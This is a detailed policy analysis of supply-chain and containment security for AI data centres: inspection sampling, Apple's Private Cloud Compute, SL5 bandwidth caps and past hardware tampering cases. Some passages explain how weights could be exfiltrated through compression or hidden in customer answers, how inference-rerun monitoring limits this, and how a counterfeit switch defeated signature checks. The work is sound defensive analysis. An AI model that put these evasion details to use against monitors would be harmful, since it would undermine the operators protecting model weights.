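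Finally, the inspector looks for radios. A server in a cluster has wired connections and rarely needs Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cellular modem, any of which could carry data past the operator's network defences. The inspector runs the server in a shielded room and scans for transmissions. Because a radio may not transmit during the test, the inspector also compares the board with its parts list. If the maker offers the radio as an optional module, staff can unplug it. If nobody can explain the radio, or any other unexpected part, staff should leave it in place and hold the server for laboratory examination.

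A licence should require an operator that finds an implant in a server to notify the regulator and keep the machine until an investigator has examined it. NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) gives government buyers different advice. It tells them to treat machines that fail its acceptance tests, which rely on security chips and platform certificates, as defective and return them. A return makes sense for an ordinary fault, but a server with an implant is evidence that could show investigators which other deliveries to open.

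Inspectors have tools and permission to open the servers, so a bribed inspector could install an implant instead of looking for one. The operator can reduce this risk by having two people from different employers work together on camera, and by fitting new seals afterwards. Clumsy handling can also break a working server, so the operator should limit how many it takes apart.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

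The best-documented commercial example of these checks is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which uses servers Apple designed around its own chips to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple may have had a particular reason for caution. Fortune (2016) relayed an unnamed source's claim that the company had long suspected someone of intercepting and altering servers it had ordered.

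The checks start at the factory. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) says that the company inventories each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. This order makes sense because the boards are easiest to photograph before the lid goes on, and the seal and switch help show whether anyone has opened the server since. The announcement doesn't specify whether the images include X-rays.

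Tom's Hardware (2025) reported in October that Apple had begun shipping these servers from a new plant in Houston to its own data centres. For servers that stay in the United States, this removes the overseas leg of the journey.

When the servers arrive, several Apple teams check them again and compare data from independent sources, while an outside observer monitors the process. A server that passes receives a certificate for keys held in its security processor. Users' devices send data only to servers with a valid certificate, so a manager cannot put an unchecked server into service to save time. A licence could similarly require the cluster's software to release model weights only to servers that hold an inspection certificate.

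Apple also pays for an outside audit. The accounting firm EY (2026) examined the process for preparing servers between May 2025 and April 2026 and concluded that Apple's controls were effective. The system description in the audit report gives more detail about the process:

- Each server must pass five validation checks before it gets a certificate.
- People from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing certificates, which they may do for thousands of servers at a time.
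- A software toolkit runs the checks in the same way each time, and the staff first confirm that they have an approved version of it.
- Further controls confirm that the offline signing equipment has not issued certificates at any other time.
- Apple must maintain a chain of custody for each server's hardware throughout its life.

Some of the servers are in buildings that belong to Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC. EY did not examine physical security at those companies, though Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports every year. EY's audit also excludes the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services. Apple publishes a new report every quarter, each covering the previous 12 months, so any lapse should be examined fairly soon.

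EY's opinion is good evidence that Apple follows its procedures, but weaker evidence that they would catch a skilled attacker, because EY gives only "reasonable assurance" about the controls and lists persistent, well-resourced attackers among their inherent limitations. A regulator could measure this with a blind test, in which an outside team plants harmless implants in a few servers and records how many the inspectors find.

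Outsiders can check Apple's software more easily than its hardware. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools Apple released that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the servers' software in a simulation. The public still has to rely on the outside observer and the auditor for the factory images and the inspection on arrival.

Unlike most operators, Apple designs both the chip and the server, so it can decide when to photograph the boards and what counts as a match. A company that buys finished NVIDIA racks would need the integrator to take the pictures. Apple faced a similar problem in June 2026, when it extended the service to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust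 from independent vendors. The announcement does not mention factory imaging, so it is not a precedent for photographing every board in a rack of standard GPUs.

### How many servers to open

Taking apart every server in a large cluster would be slow, so the operator may want to inspect a random sample. Suppose a delivery has N servers, K of which are bad, and an inspector opens n of them with a test that never misses. There are C(N, n) possible samples. A sample misses the problem only if all its servers come from the N − K good ones, and there are C(N − K, n) samples like that. The chance of catching at least one bad server is therefore

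P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This is the formula behind the accelerator samples given earlier. When the sample is a small part of the delivery, each pick has roughly the same chance p = K/N of finding a bad server, and the formula simplifies to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects a fraction p of servers, the chance that n random inspections all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n must be about 3/p. An operator needs about 300 inspections to catch a problem that affects 1% of servers. This number hardly depends on the size of the delivery, so sampling is very efficient for a large cluster.

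As with the accelerators, sampling servers is efficient only against widespread tampering. If just one server has been altered, the exact formula reduces to P = n/N, the number of servers inspected divided by the number delivered. In a delivery of 10,000 servers, or 40,000 GPUs at four to a server, inspecting 300 would have only a 3% chance of catching it.

| Servers inspected out of 10,000 | 100 bad | 10 bad | 1 bad |
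|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99% | 65% | 10% |
| 5,000 | More than 99% | More than 99% | 50% |
| 9,500 | More than 99% | More than 99% | 95% |

An attacker can calculate these odds too, and could alter 22 servers with a slightly better than even chance that 300 inspections would miss them all. Real tests also miss some implants. If a test detects only half of the implants in the servers it examines, 300 inspections would catch tampering that affects 1% of servers about 78% of the time, and a single altered server 1.5% of the time.

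A thief who wants model weights may need only one server, so the single-server column matters most to an AI operator. When only one server has been altered, a mediocre check of every machine is far better than a perfect check of a few. If photographing all 10,000 servers revealed half of the implants, it would catch the altered server 50% of the time, while a flawless laboratory examination of 300 servers would catch it 3% of the time.

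A licence could therefore set the number of machines, which Thiergart and colleagues leave open in the SL5 draft, by the type of check:

| Check | Servers covered | Result that stops installation |
|---|---|---|
| Seals, markings and custody record | All | A broken or mismatched seal, or an unexplained gap |
| Weight, serial numbers and device keys | All | A difference from the factory's list |
| Photographs of the boards | All, at the factory before sealing | A part that is not on the approved list |
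| X-rays, electrical tests and radio scan | About 300 at random, plus every suspect server | A difference that the maker cannot explain |

The operator can also use the results of the universal checks to decide where to apply the slow ones. If a truck carrying 50 servers arrives with a suspicious seal, the operator can X-ray all 50, whereas a 3% random sample would probably include only one or two. The random sample is still necessary because a careful attacker will leave the seals looking perfect, and because sampling can reveal a batch that someone altered before the factory took its photographs.

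Apple also reduces the risk from a single altered server by hiding who sent each request from the equipment that assigns requests to servers. The user's device then encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. Someone who controls one server therefore can't direct a chosen person's data to it, and would have to alter many servers to have a good chance of receiving that data. Sampling is good at catching an attack that large. This method protects individual users but not the model's weights, because every server that runs the model needs at least part of them.

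## The case for assuming some hardware is compromised

An inspector who opens 300 servers out of 10,000 will probably miss a single altered server, and a chip with a hardware Trojan can pass both attestation and an X-ray. Some security specialists conclude that no buyer can fully verify modern hardware. They would make it a condition of the licence that the model weights would stay in the building even if an attacker controlled one component.

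In the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) recommend a similar starting point, called zero trust. Designers assume breaches are inevitable, so they require every user, device and program to prove its identity continuously. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that intense demand has left AI hardware with a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain.

Containment is attractive mainly because it works even if nobody knows what is wrong. A limit on outgoing data slows a thief whether the thief uses a Trojan, an altered BMC or a bribed administrator. Containment also leaves less to check, since a cluster has thousands of components but may need only a few cables to the outside.

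### How the SL5 design contains a bad component

The purchasing and inspection controls in the SL5 draft are meant to keep compromised hardware out, while its network design limits the harm from any that gets in. Thiergart and colleagues describe two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is for developing, training and internally using models. It can span several sites but has no connection to any outside network. It contains Weight Enclaves, the only groups of machines with direct access to the protected weights.

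Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only tested, signed code. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. A hardware device limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and staff must use encrypted drives to carry anything too large to send at that rate.

Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices made by different companies. The second device encrypts the first one's output, so if one leaks its key, the other still protects the data. If each device independently had a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, the chance that both were would be 1 in 10,000. But if both used the same model of random-number chip, and that chip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the combined risk would rise to about 1 in 900. The draft only requires different manufacturers, so a licence should also require a comparison of the devices' parts lists.

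The draft also recommends diverse suppliers for critical components, but the benefit depends on how the operator arranges the parts. With two encryptors from different suppliers in series, an attacker has to compromise both. If an operator instead buys half its network switches from each of two companies, an attacker can get in by infiltrating just one, although the other company's switches should be unaffected.

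The draft has no specific control for BMCs. Guo and Tomlinson explain that AI data centres connect them to a separate management network. An eight-rack GB300 cluster has at least 216 BMCs. If that network also had an internet connection, perhaps for a vendor's remote support, a compromised BMC could send data out, bypassing the cap. A licence should require the management network to have no outside connection, stop BMCs from contacting one another, and count any data that leaves this network towards the cap.

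### The cap in numbers

Thiergart and colleagues want the cap to prevent theft of the weights even if nobody notices the attempt, but they have not yet chosen a limit. The time a thief needs is the size of the weights divided by the permitted rate:

T = M / r

Transferring one terabyte (10¹² bytes) takes a million seconds, or about 12 days, at one megabyte per second. At ten kilobytes per second, it takes about three years. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a model stolen that slowly may no longer be valuable when the last piece arrives.

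Compression can greatly shorten these times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that a stolen model doesn't have to run in compressed form, because the thief can repair it later with further training. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a codebook, then retrained the restored model.

| Compression of 1 TB of weights | At 1 MB per second | At 10 kB per second |
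|---|---|---|
| None | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 16 times | 17 hours | 72 days |
| 100 times | 3 hours | 12 days |

The evidence is better for the 16-fold figure. At roughly that compression, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, down from 56.5%. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at slightly weaker compression, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The 100-fold figure is an extrapolation. Brown and colleagues found that the compressed weights of a much larger model stayed close to the originals, but they did not fully test its performance. The ratios also assume 16 bits per weight, so they would be only a quarter as large for a file that already used 4 bits.

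A cautious regulator would set the cap on the assumption that a thief will compress the weights. For the theft of a terabyte of weights to take at least a year, the cap would have to be about 2 kilobytes per second against 16-fold compression and about 320 bytes per second against 100-fold. It should also apply to all copies together. If ten enclaves held the same model and each could send 10 kilobytes per second, a thief with access to all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in under four months.

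No practical bandwidth cap can protect a small secret. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in about three milliseconds at 10 kilobytes per second. If that key protected model weights on a drive in transit between enclaves, a thief with the key who intercepted the drive could read the weights without sending them over the network. The operator therefore has to guard the drives as carefully as the servers.

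### What an assessor could test

An assessor could check all these measures before the weights arrive. The tests below illustrate what a licence might require.

| Measure | Test | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Separate BMC network | From one BMC's port, try to reach other BMCs, the main network and the internet | Any connection |
| No outside connections | Trace every cable that leaves the area and scan for radio signals | A cable or signal that nobody can explain |
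| Two encryptors in series | Record the traffic after each device, then switch each off in turn | Readable data, or a link that still works with one device off |
| Diverse suppliers | Compare the parts and firmware of devices that back each other up | A shared part that could defeat both |
| Cap on outgoing data | Send data as fast as possible for a day and measure it with independent equipment | More than 864 megabytes, for a cap of 10 kilobytes per second |

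The assessor could then test the whole design by acting as a compromised component. The operator would put a terabyte of random numbers in an enclave and give the assessor full control of one server there. Random numbers are a good substitute for weights because nobody can compress them. After a week of attempts under the same cap, the assessor should have extracted no more than about 6 gigabytes. NIST's text for this control already includes such tests but lets each organisation decide how often to run them.

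The tests need repeating because staff tend to make exceptions to isolation. O'Brien (2026), in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, reports that data-centre operators often cross the gap between their building controls and office networks for reporting or maintenance, using USB drives, software links or remote-access portals. Staff could make similar exceptions for an AI cluster within months of it passing its first test.

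The SL5 design is at an early stage. According to MATS, a research programme, the SL5 team is prototyping mock data centres with leading AI companies. These would be good places to try the tests before a government made them compulsory.

### Data centres that neither side trusts

Researchers studying international AI agreements have considered a harder version of this problem. Suppose two rival countries agree to limits on AI, and one wants to check the other's data centres. The inspecting country can't trust the chips there, because their designers, makers and operators might all be helping to hide a violation. The other country can't trust the inspectors' equipment, which might contain spying devices.

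*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted cluster" that the two sides secure together. The inspecting side supplies, guards and operates the computers, which rerun samples of the inspected side's work. The inspected side controls the room around them. It blocks unapproved cables and radio signals, searches people for storage devices as they leave, and limits how much information comes out. These controls can keep its secrets safe even if the computers are compromised.

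An operator with racks it cannot fully verify is in much the same position as the country that controls the room. It doesn't need to know everything about the machines as long as it controls every way out of the room. Unlike the country, the operator also needs the machines to give correct answers, and controlling the room doesn't ensure that.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest a bandwidth cap to keep chips out of large training runs. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, so it could still answer text queries but couldn't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, which is encouraging for the SL5 cap. However, a link fast enough for text queries might also be fast enough to leak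 the model's weights.

Both groups of researchers are cautious about how soon such systems could work. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. None of the trusted clusters they describe existed when they wrote.

### Clusters that serve customers

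Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company that uses AI to automate its own research, so the SL5 Network has no public services. A commercial cluster, by contrast, has to send answers to customers all day. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical text user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A cap of 10 kilobytes per second on outgoing data would be enough for about 29,000 such users if they spread their use evenly, and one megabyte per second would be enough for about 2.9 million. If each user also received half an hour of video a day, one megabyte per second would be enough for only about 75 people.

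A popular service therefore needs a cap high enough that a thief could leak the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary answers. Brown and colleagues consider an attacker who controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each text answer for hidden data. On their assumptions, leaking a model with 1.8 trillion parameters would take about 6,000 days uncompressed, but 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the operator had a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2% to 83%.

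FAI warns that ordinary detection tools may not keep up with the volume of data in AI systems, so monitoring every answer may be impractical. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking a random sample. The operator logs each question, answer and random seed, the number that determines the model's choices between possible words. An isolated server then reruns some of the questions with the same seeds. The answers should be nearly identical, so a thief can hide data only in the small differences that rounding errors normally cause.

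In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this method reduced the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. But compressing the weights 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks. The method also works only if the checking server is trustworthy, the logs are secure, and the data has no other way out, such as a radio or an unguarded BMC.

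Strict isolation is also a problem for companies that train one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre to train across them in near real time. The SL5 cap might make this impossible, and Thiergart and colleagues list the conflict as an open question. A licence could require full isolation for clusters used only for internal research, and allow a higher cap with sample checks for clusters that serve customers.

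### Sabotage and silent corruption

A compromised accelerator can damage a model without sending anything out. It might introduce small errors during training or change a few answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase. A cap on outbound data wouldn't affect either attack.

Isolation gives some protection, because an attacker can't easily send a command to hardware with no outside connection. Baker and colleagues make this point about monitoring devices, which someone might otherwise sabotage all at once. But a timer could activate a Trojan without an outside command, or the attacker could hide the trigger in training data. The SL5 draft requires operators to hold and screen all incoming data, though Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening isn't enough against a sophisticated attacker.

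Operators already deal with accidental errors of this kind. Guo and Tomlinson explain that many defective chips pass factory tests and then produce wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google uses software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to find such errors. The same methods could expose crude sabotage, but a well-made Trojan could behave normally during screening.

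A stronger check is to repeat some of the work on a different kind of chip. If the operator used the same model of accelerator for both runs, the same Trojan could give the same wrong answer twice. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on other hardware and looking for approximate agreement. Results normally differ slightly between chips, so this check could miss subtle tampering. Repeating only some of the work could also miss rare errors. If an accelerator corrupted one answer in 10,000, the operator would need to recompute about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of including a bad one.

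### The devices at the boundary

With containment, the operator has to trust the encryptors, rate limiters and management switches instead of the servers, and an attacker could tamper with those devices. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that dedicated security devices also have a poor record.

But these devices are much easier to check than a GPU. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping monitoring devices as simple as possible, publishing their designs, scanning them and taking some apart. An operator could apply the same rules to its boundary devices. A cluster might need only a few of them, so inspectors could examine every one and avoid the weaknesses of sampling.

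The SL5 draft requires two suppliers for encryptors but not for rate limiters, even though the rate cap is its last defence against theft of the weights. A licence could require two limiters in series from different companies, with no shared critical parts. An attacker would then have to compromise both to raise the rate. But a fault in either device, or sabotage by either supplier, could cut the connection, so the operator would need tested spares on site.

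## Has AI or server hardware been tampered with in transit or manufacture?

How much checking a regulator should require depends partly on how often people tamper with hardware. If they almost never do, attestation, which costs little per device, might be enough without escorts and X-rays. The public evidence varies a lot in quality. Leaked documents and court records show that a government has intercepted network equipment and that criminals have sold counterfeits on a huge scale. Reports of spy chips on server boards remain disputed, and China's suspicion of a backdoor in an NVIDIA chip is only an allegation.

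### Interception by the NSA

The best-documented case of interdiction comes from the US government. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the NSA's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repackaged them and sent them on. The article ranks these operations among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit because they gave it access to networks that were otherwise hard to reach. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article with his 2014 book on the Snowden leaks.

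In one operation, the NSA altered equipment bound for Syria's state telephone company. Several months later, a beacon in the equipment contacted the agency's servers. Staff had expected access to the country's internet backbone, but found that the mobile phone network also used it. They began collecting records of who called whom and from where.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* (2019) describes a second success from a 2013 NSA slide, in which the agency intercepted an order from a manufacturer in China for a network that carried classified internet phone calls. The evidence about other countries is thinner. A US intelligence wiki reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up front companies to get access to computer components. It also reported that the French service had supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services and could read everything on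 them, but the source for this had only indirect access.

The NSA described its operations to its own staff in these documents, so there is little reason to doubt that they happened. The documents don't show how many shipments the agency altered, or whether the beacons were extra chips or changed firmware. They are also more than ten years old and concern telecoms equipment. But a company that keeps its model weights on an isolated network is the kind of target the NSA used this method against, and other capable states could do the same.

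News reports linked Cisco's products to the interceptions. Cisco responded in *Customer Recommendations* that the leaked document contained no information about specific Cisco products. By 2015 it was shipping equipment to fake addresses to foil the agency, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Entries Tagged "implants"*. An AI operator could hardly disguise a delivery of hundreds of racks, but it could order spare switches and network cards under another name.

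### Trackers in AI servers

The closest case to an AI cluster also involves US authorities. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters story carried by The Nation Thailand, reported that the authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips they thought smugglers might divert to China. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, and five others in the server supply chain were aware of it.

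The trackers were usually in the packaging, but one 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips also had small trackers inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Supermicro servers. Dell said it was not aware of any such government programme, and NVIDIA said it does not install secret trackers in its products. Neither statement rules out that officials added trackers later.

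All of Reuters' sources were anonymous, so this evidence is weaker than the NSA's own documents. If the sources are right, people other than the manufacturer have put hidden trackers in AI servers before delivery, and resellers have opened servers to remove the trackers. A tracker reports a location and doesn't steal model weights, but someone who can install one has enough time with the server to install a more harmful device.

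An operator who complies with a licence might find one of these trackers. Inspectors could not quickly tell it from a foreign spy device, so they should report it like any other implant. The regulator can then ask law enforcement about it in confidence.

Chip smuggling was still in the news in late 2026. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026) covers a debate about whether the United States is doing enough to keep advanced chips out of China. The debate is not about whether anyone has altered the chips.

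### Counterfeit network equipment

Counterfeiting is the most common problem with firm evidence behind it. In May 2024, a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy of Florida to 78 months in prison for selling fake Cisco equipment. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), he ran at least 19 companies and about 25 Amazon and eBay storefronts. They imported tens of thousands of devices from China and Hong Kong and took in more than $100 million. Aksoy agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution.

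Most of the devices were older or cheaper Cisco models, some used, that counterfeiters had modified to pass as new and more expensive ones. They often added pirated software and components that defeated Cisco's authenticity checks. When prosecutors charged Aksoy, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) put the devices' total retail value at over $1 billion, but by the time he was sentenced the figure was "hundreds of millions".

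The fakes turned up in hospitals, schools and classified military systems, including some that supported F-15 and F-22 fighter jets. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but Aksoy often reordered from the same supplier afterwards. When Cisco told him to stop, he had his lawyer send forged documents in reply. An operator therefore shouldn't accept a reseller's paperwork without confirming it with the manufacturer.

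*The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes a search for backdoors in counterfeit Cisco switches. An IT company had found that some of its switches stopped working after a software upgrade, and the vendor said they were probably fakes. The company asked the security firm F-Secure to investigate, and Janushkevich's team compared two of the counterfeits with a genuine switch.

The first counterfeit had a small extra circuit on the underside of its processor board, wired to a memory chip that held start-up code. The circuit took advantage of a flaw in the way the switch started:

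1. The switch's security processor read the code from the memory chip and checked its signature. The extra circuit let this first reading through unchanged.
2. The processor then read the same code again in order to run it. This time the circuit replaced some of the bytes.
3. The altered code weakened the signature checks on the next pieces of software, so they could be altered too.
4. The main software finally ran with its test for counterfeit hardware disabled.

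This closely resembles the BMC implant described earlier, except that its purpose was fraud. It also shows one way attestation can fail. The main software file stored on the switch had the same hash as Cisco's original because the changes happened only after the file had loaded, so a check of stored files would have passed the switch. To catch this kind of tampering, a device has to measure the code it actually runs, using a component the implant can't reach.

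The makers of the second counterfeit had redesigned the board. They had replaced the memory chip with an unknown chip whose markings had been removed with a laser. The team could not analyse the chip's contents further because they appeared to be encrypted. Janushkevich concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that neither switch had a backdoor. He also thought the forgers had either obtained Cisco's design files or spent heavily on copying a genuine board. An intelligence agency trying to steal a leading AI model could put in at least as much effort as these forgers did to sell switches.

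The risk to an AI cluster is highest when the operator buys switches, transceivers and replacement parts separately, especially scarce parts from an unfamiliar reseller.

### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made in China for the US company Supermicro. The chips supposedly connected to the servers' BMCs and reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg relied on 17 anonymous sources.

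Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. Apple told Congress it was "simply wrong", according to SecurityWeek, and Supermicro sent its denial to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those two denials deserve more weight than ordinary press statements because a company that lies to Congress or its regulator risks prosecution. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Apple had reportedly suspected earlier that someone was intercepting its servers, but it could have suspected this without ever finding a chip.

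Supermicro then commissioned an outside investigation. It told customers that the investigators had tested a "representative sample" of boards, including the type in Bloomberg's article, and found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identified the investigating firm as Nardello & Co and reported that it had also examined software and design files.

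The audit is useful evidence against tampering on a large scale. It is weaker against a few altered batches, and Supermicro's letter does not give the sample size. Suppose someone had altered one board in 1,000 and Nardello tested 300 at random. The chance that it would have missed every altered board is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%

The design files would show a chip that someone had added to Supermicro's own drawings, but not one that a factory had added to its local copy.

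Bloomberg returned to the subject in 2021 with a longer investigation. Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, interviewed more than 50 people and made three main claims:

- **Start-up code:** In 2010, the Pentagon found thousands of Supermicro servers sending information about its networks to China. Someone had hidden instructions in the code that starts the machine.
- **Updates:** In 2014, Intel traced a breach to malware that it had downloaded from Supermicro's update site.
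- **Added chips:** The FBI found extra chips on small batches of boards and warned a number of companies from 2015 onwards.

Intel partly confirmed the second claim, saying it had found a problem in 2014 in "non-Intel software on two systems" and had lost no data. But even in Bloomberg's account, the firmware in that update was genuine and the malware came in the same ZIP file. So the best-supported claim in the story is about a compromised website rather than altered hardware.

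Several people spoke on the record about the added chips. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, said he had received a warning in 2015. Mike Janke, an adviser to two security firms, said the firms had examined tampered boards for the government and confirmed that the chips were there. However, they all repeated what officials or colleagues had told them, and none claimed to have examined a board himself. Their accounts make it likely that officials warned some companies, but do not show that the warnings were correct.

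The NSA said it could not confirm that the Pentagon incident "ever occurred", which is not a denial. Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and said that no customer or agency had ever told it about a malicious chip. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that no customer had publicly reported finding one, and Bloomberg did not produce a board for outsiders to examine with either story.

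The best reason to doubt the 2018 story of mass tampering at Apple and Amazon is that no one has publicly produced an altered board. If such boards had reached about 30 companies, hundreds of engineers would have had a chance to find one, and a single photograph with a laboratory report could have settled the argument. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, Schneier recalled that in 2018 he found the story plausible but did not think it was real. The story is probably wrong. A smaller operation that the government kept secret is possible, but the public evidence is too weak to justify a licence condition.

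In a 2010 criminal case, Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a Marine Corps network centre in Iraq, testified that the military had bought many Lenovo laptops with a chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Three former officials supported his account to Bloomberg. Lenovo said it had not known of the testimony and that the military had never raised such a concern. As with Supermicro, no technical analysis accompanied the claim.

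### China's questions about the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The concern was that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely (Fortune, 2025).

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of China's notice summoning NVIDIA. The regulator based its concern on US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and on claims attributed to unnamed American experts that NVIDIA's tracking and shutdown technology was mature. The notice did not describe any test of an H20 or identify a suspicious circuit. Such a summons is usually not a penalty under Chinese law, and this one required NVIDIA only to explain the risks and submit documents.

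NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that chips should never have such features. Both sides had other interests at stake, since China wanted to encourage the use of domestic chips and NVIDIA wanted to keep its Chinese customers.

The allegation is therefore weak, but a buyer would have trouble settling it alone. Attestation cannot help because it depends on the maker the buyer suspects. The buyer would have to rely on containment or an independent examination of the chip and its firmware.

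### What a lack of confirmed cases is worth

No hardware Trojan has been publicly confirmed in a commercial server, but this offers little reassurance because laboratories rarely examine server chips at the circuit level. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told The Intercept that the only way to clear a server completely is to test it destructively against a known-good example, which is "difficult to impossible" to define.

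A few clean results would prove little. Even if laboratories examined 1,000 randomly chosen servers and found no Trojan, the sampling formula given earlier would let them be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3%, or 3,000 servers per million. If their tests caught only half of all Trojans, that limit would double to 0.6%. In practice, servers are not chosen for examination at random, and a spy agency's most likely targets may never let outsiders examine their machines.

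In a secret 2009 report, US intelligence agencies acknowledged that they had little information on supply-chain attacks, largely because they lacked the access and technology to detect them reliably. They added that victims were unwilling to report incidents. Known cases often came to light by luck. The NSA's interceptions became public only through a leak, and the fake switches might have stayed in service if nobody had upgraded them.

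Still, the lack of cases is evidence that some kinds of attack haven't happened. Repair technicians, researchers and network monitors would have many chances to notice an implant on tens of thousands of boards, so tampering on that scale is unlikely to have stayed hidden for years. The argument is weaker for an implant in a few chosen machines, and it hardly applies to a dormant Trojan, because the chip looks normal to everyone who handles it.

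Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Intercept that an attack during design or manufacture is very risky for the attacker and that many less risky methods exist. These include stealing passwords and exploiting flaws in genuine firmware. Because attackers have these safer options, there is good reason to expect few Trojans, but less so in a cluster with strong network security, where those options may fail.

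### Which checks would have caught each case

| Case | Evidence | Checks most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| NSA interceptions | The agency's own documents | Custody records; then board photographs or attestation, depending on the implant |
| Trackers in AI servers | Anonymous sources, several in the supply chain | Opening the server; a radio scan |
| Counterfeit Cisco equipment | A guilty plea, seized goods and a laboratory analysis | Authorised sellers; a certified key in each device |
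| Malware from an update site | Partly confirmed by Intel | Checking the signature on every downloaded file |
| Altered Supermicro start-up code | Former officials, mostly anonymous; disputed | Limits on outgoing data |
| Added chips on Supermicro boards | Second-hand accounts; disputed | Comparison with a known-good board; X-rays for a chip hidden between layers |
| Backdoor in the H20 | An allegation without published technical evidence | Containment |

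Attestation would probably have missed the altered start-up code. Bloomberg's sources believed the attackers had got into Supermicro's engineering work. If so, the company would have signed the malicious code and published matching reference values. The Pentagon's security team reportedly found the problem by noticing unusual network traffic.

Traffic monitoring has to continue after the hardware goes into service. The Syrian beacon first contacted the NSA after several months, so a week of tests on arrival might have missed it. The beacon could not have reached the NSA from a network with no outside connection.

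Past cases suggest that counterfeits are likely in any large purchase of network equipment or spare parts from resellers. Interception is much rarer, but at least one government has done it repeatedly, and a cluster with valuable weights would be an attractive target. The attacker would probably alter a few chosen machines, which a random sample of 300 would usually miss, and this strengthens the case for custody records, photographs and attestation on every machine. The evidence is weakest for tampering inside the chip, so a regulator would have to justify expensive chip examinations by the damage a Trojan could do rather than by any known case.

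## Does genuine firmware mean safe firmware?

Recent research on BMCs and start-up firmware supports critics who say that the maker's own firmware often contains serious flaws. These critics object to treating a match with the maker's reference values as the main test for accepting a device, as supporters of attestation do. They argue that an attacker may not need to change anything before delivery, and can instead wait until the cluster holds model weights and then break in through genuine code. However, most of the attacks in the research need access that an operator can restrict.

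### Flaws in genuine BMC firmware

In 2025, NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find their weaknesses, examined BMC firmware that is common in data-centre servers. The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. The team had no source code, so it reverse-engineered a copy of the firmware. It found 18 vulnerabilities and built nine working exploits.

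| What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|
| A network connection to the BMC | Valid usernames, and data for guessing passwords offline |
| A network connection to the BMC | The ability to run code on the BMC without logging in |
| A BMC login | Every user's password, sensitive files and access to working memory |
| Control of the BMC | Control of the host's operating system without a host password |

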